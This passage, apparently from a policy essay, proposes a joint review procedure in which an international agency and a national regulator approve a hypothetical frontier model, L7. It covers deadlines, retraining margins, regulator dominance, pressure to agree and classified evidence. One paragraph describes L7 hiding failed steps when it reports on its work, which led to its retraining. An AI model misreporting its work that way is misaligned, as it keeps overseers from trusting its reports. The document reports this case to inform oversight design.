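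A reviewer's silence should not count as approval. Scholefield and colleagues cite Miotti and Wasil's view that developers should have to provide positive evidence of safety, whereas automatic approval would leave the reviewer to show that a model is unsafe. But a reviewer that never decides is in effect refusing the model without giving reasons, so on day 120 it must either approve L7 or refuse it and say what is missing.

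A reviewer that has to stop testing can also rely on the other's review. Suppose the agency has to stop on day 40, as Britain's institute had to stop its riskiest hacking tests in 2026. The regulator finishes its review on day 70, and the agency finishes checking the regulator's report by day 90. If the regulator has to stop instead, the agency finishes its review on day 85 and the regulator finishes checking the report on day 105. In both cases the published decision must state that it relies on the other reviewer's work. If this happened often, governments would be paying for a second approval that added little.

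### When the model changes

| Change during the review | What the reviewers do | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| No claim in the safety case depends on it | Note the change | None |
| New safeguards, tools or monitoring, but the same weights | Reopen the claims that depend on them | Up to 15 days |
| New weights, with test results within agreed margins | Repeat a fixed set of core tests | 10 days |
| New weights, with results outside those margins | Require a new application | Back to day 0 |

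On day 48, Larkfield retrains L7 because the agency has found that L7 sometimes hides failed steps when it reports on its work. Both reviewers receive the new version on the same day. In the repeated tests, L7's success rate on network attacks rises from 60% to 63%, within the agreed margin of five points. Every later date slips by ten days, so the decisions come out on day 100.

The reviewers measure the margin from the version Larkfield filed on day 0. Otherwise the company could retrain L7 five times, gain three points each time, and end up 15 points higher without crossing the limit.

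Larkfield may retrain the model once for its own reasons, but retraining it again requires a new application. Changes a reviewer asks for don't count towards this limit, because counting them would give the company a reason not to fix known faults. Either reviewer can also require a new application if it explains why the fixed tests might miss something, because a model may score the same as before and still have learned to do something nobody tested.

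### Dominance and pressure to agree

The obvious threat to this design is a national regulator much stronger than the agency. For most frontier models, that regulator would be American. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, have each published a plan for regulating AI, and that all three plans include a US-led body. The US government can already affect users everywhere. In June 2026, it caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

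Recording first views on day 30 protects the agency's opinion but not its access to the model. The agency needs a legal right to receive the dossier and L7 directly from Larkfield, since a government that passes them on can also hold them back. A treaty could grant that right, but the government could still break the treaty, so other countries would need something to withhold in return, such as the chips in Belfield's plan or the trade in Trager and colleagues'. No timetable can make up for a refusal to take part by the country with the leading developers.

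Even two equally strong reviewers may feel pressure to agree. If each independently misses one flaw in ten, as in the earlier example, both miss 1% of flaws and only one of them catches another 18%. If that reviewer drops its objection in a fifth of these cases after the two have talked, 4.6% of all flaws get through. If it does so in half of them, 10% get through, the same as with a single reviewer.

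The two teams still have to talk, because many objections rest on mistakes. But each reviewer should explain why it dropped any objection between day 30 and its decision, such as new data, an error it found, or a better argument. An outside auditor could then look at the objections dropped without new data. If most of them came from the agency, the agency is probably deferring to the regulator.

### Leaks and divided answers

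The evidence that is most dangerous to share is often what most needs a second opinion. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend working separately on sensitive national security tests because of the risk of leaks. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the international network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case.

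For L7, ordinary test results go to both reviewers. Details of training methods stay at Larkfield, where both reviewers can read them. The biology evidence is the hardest case because it could help someone make a weapon. The agency sends two specialists with security clearance to examine it on site, and they take away only their conclusions.

National secrecy law may not allow even that. The United States has run a classified benchmarking process since June 2026, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. If the regulator can't show the agency its classified results, the agency has to run its own tests or say publicly that it could not assess that part of the case. It should not count the regulator's word as a second judgment.

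Larkfield could also try to play the reviewers against each other, by telling the agency that the regulator is already satisfied with its security or by giving each a different answer to the same question. The procedure makes this difficult, because every document and answer goes to both reviewers. Until they exchange their first views, each ignores anything the company says about the other's opinion. Larkfield also gains little from winning over the more lenient reviewer, since it has to win over both.

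A developer may still move to a country with a more lenient regulator. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that fragmented rules make this more likely. An agency that applies the same standard everywhere would limit the benefit of moving, provided it does its own review. It should therefore rely only on regulators whose work it has examined, and fully review models from everywhere else.
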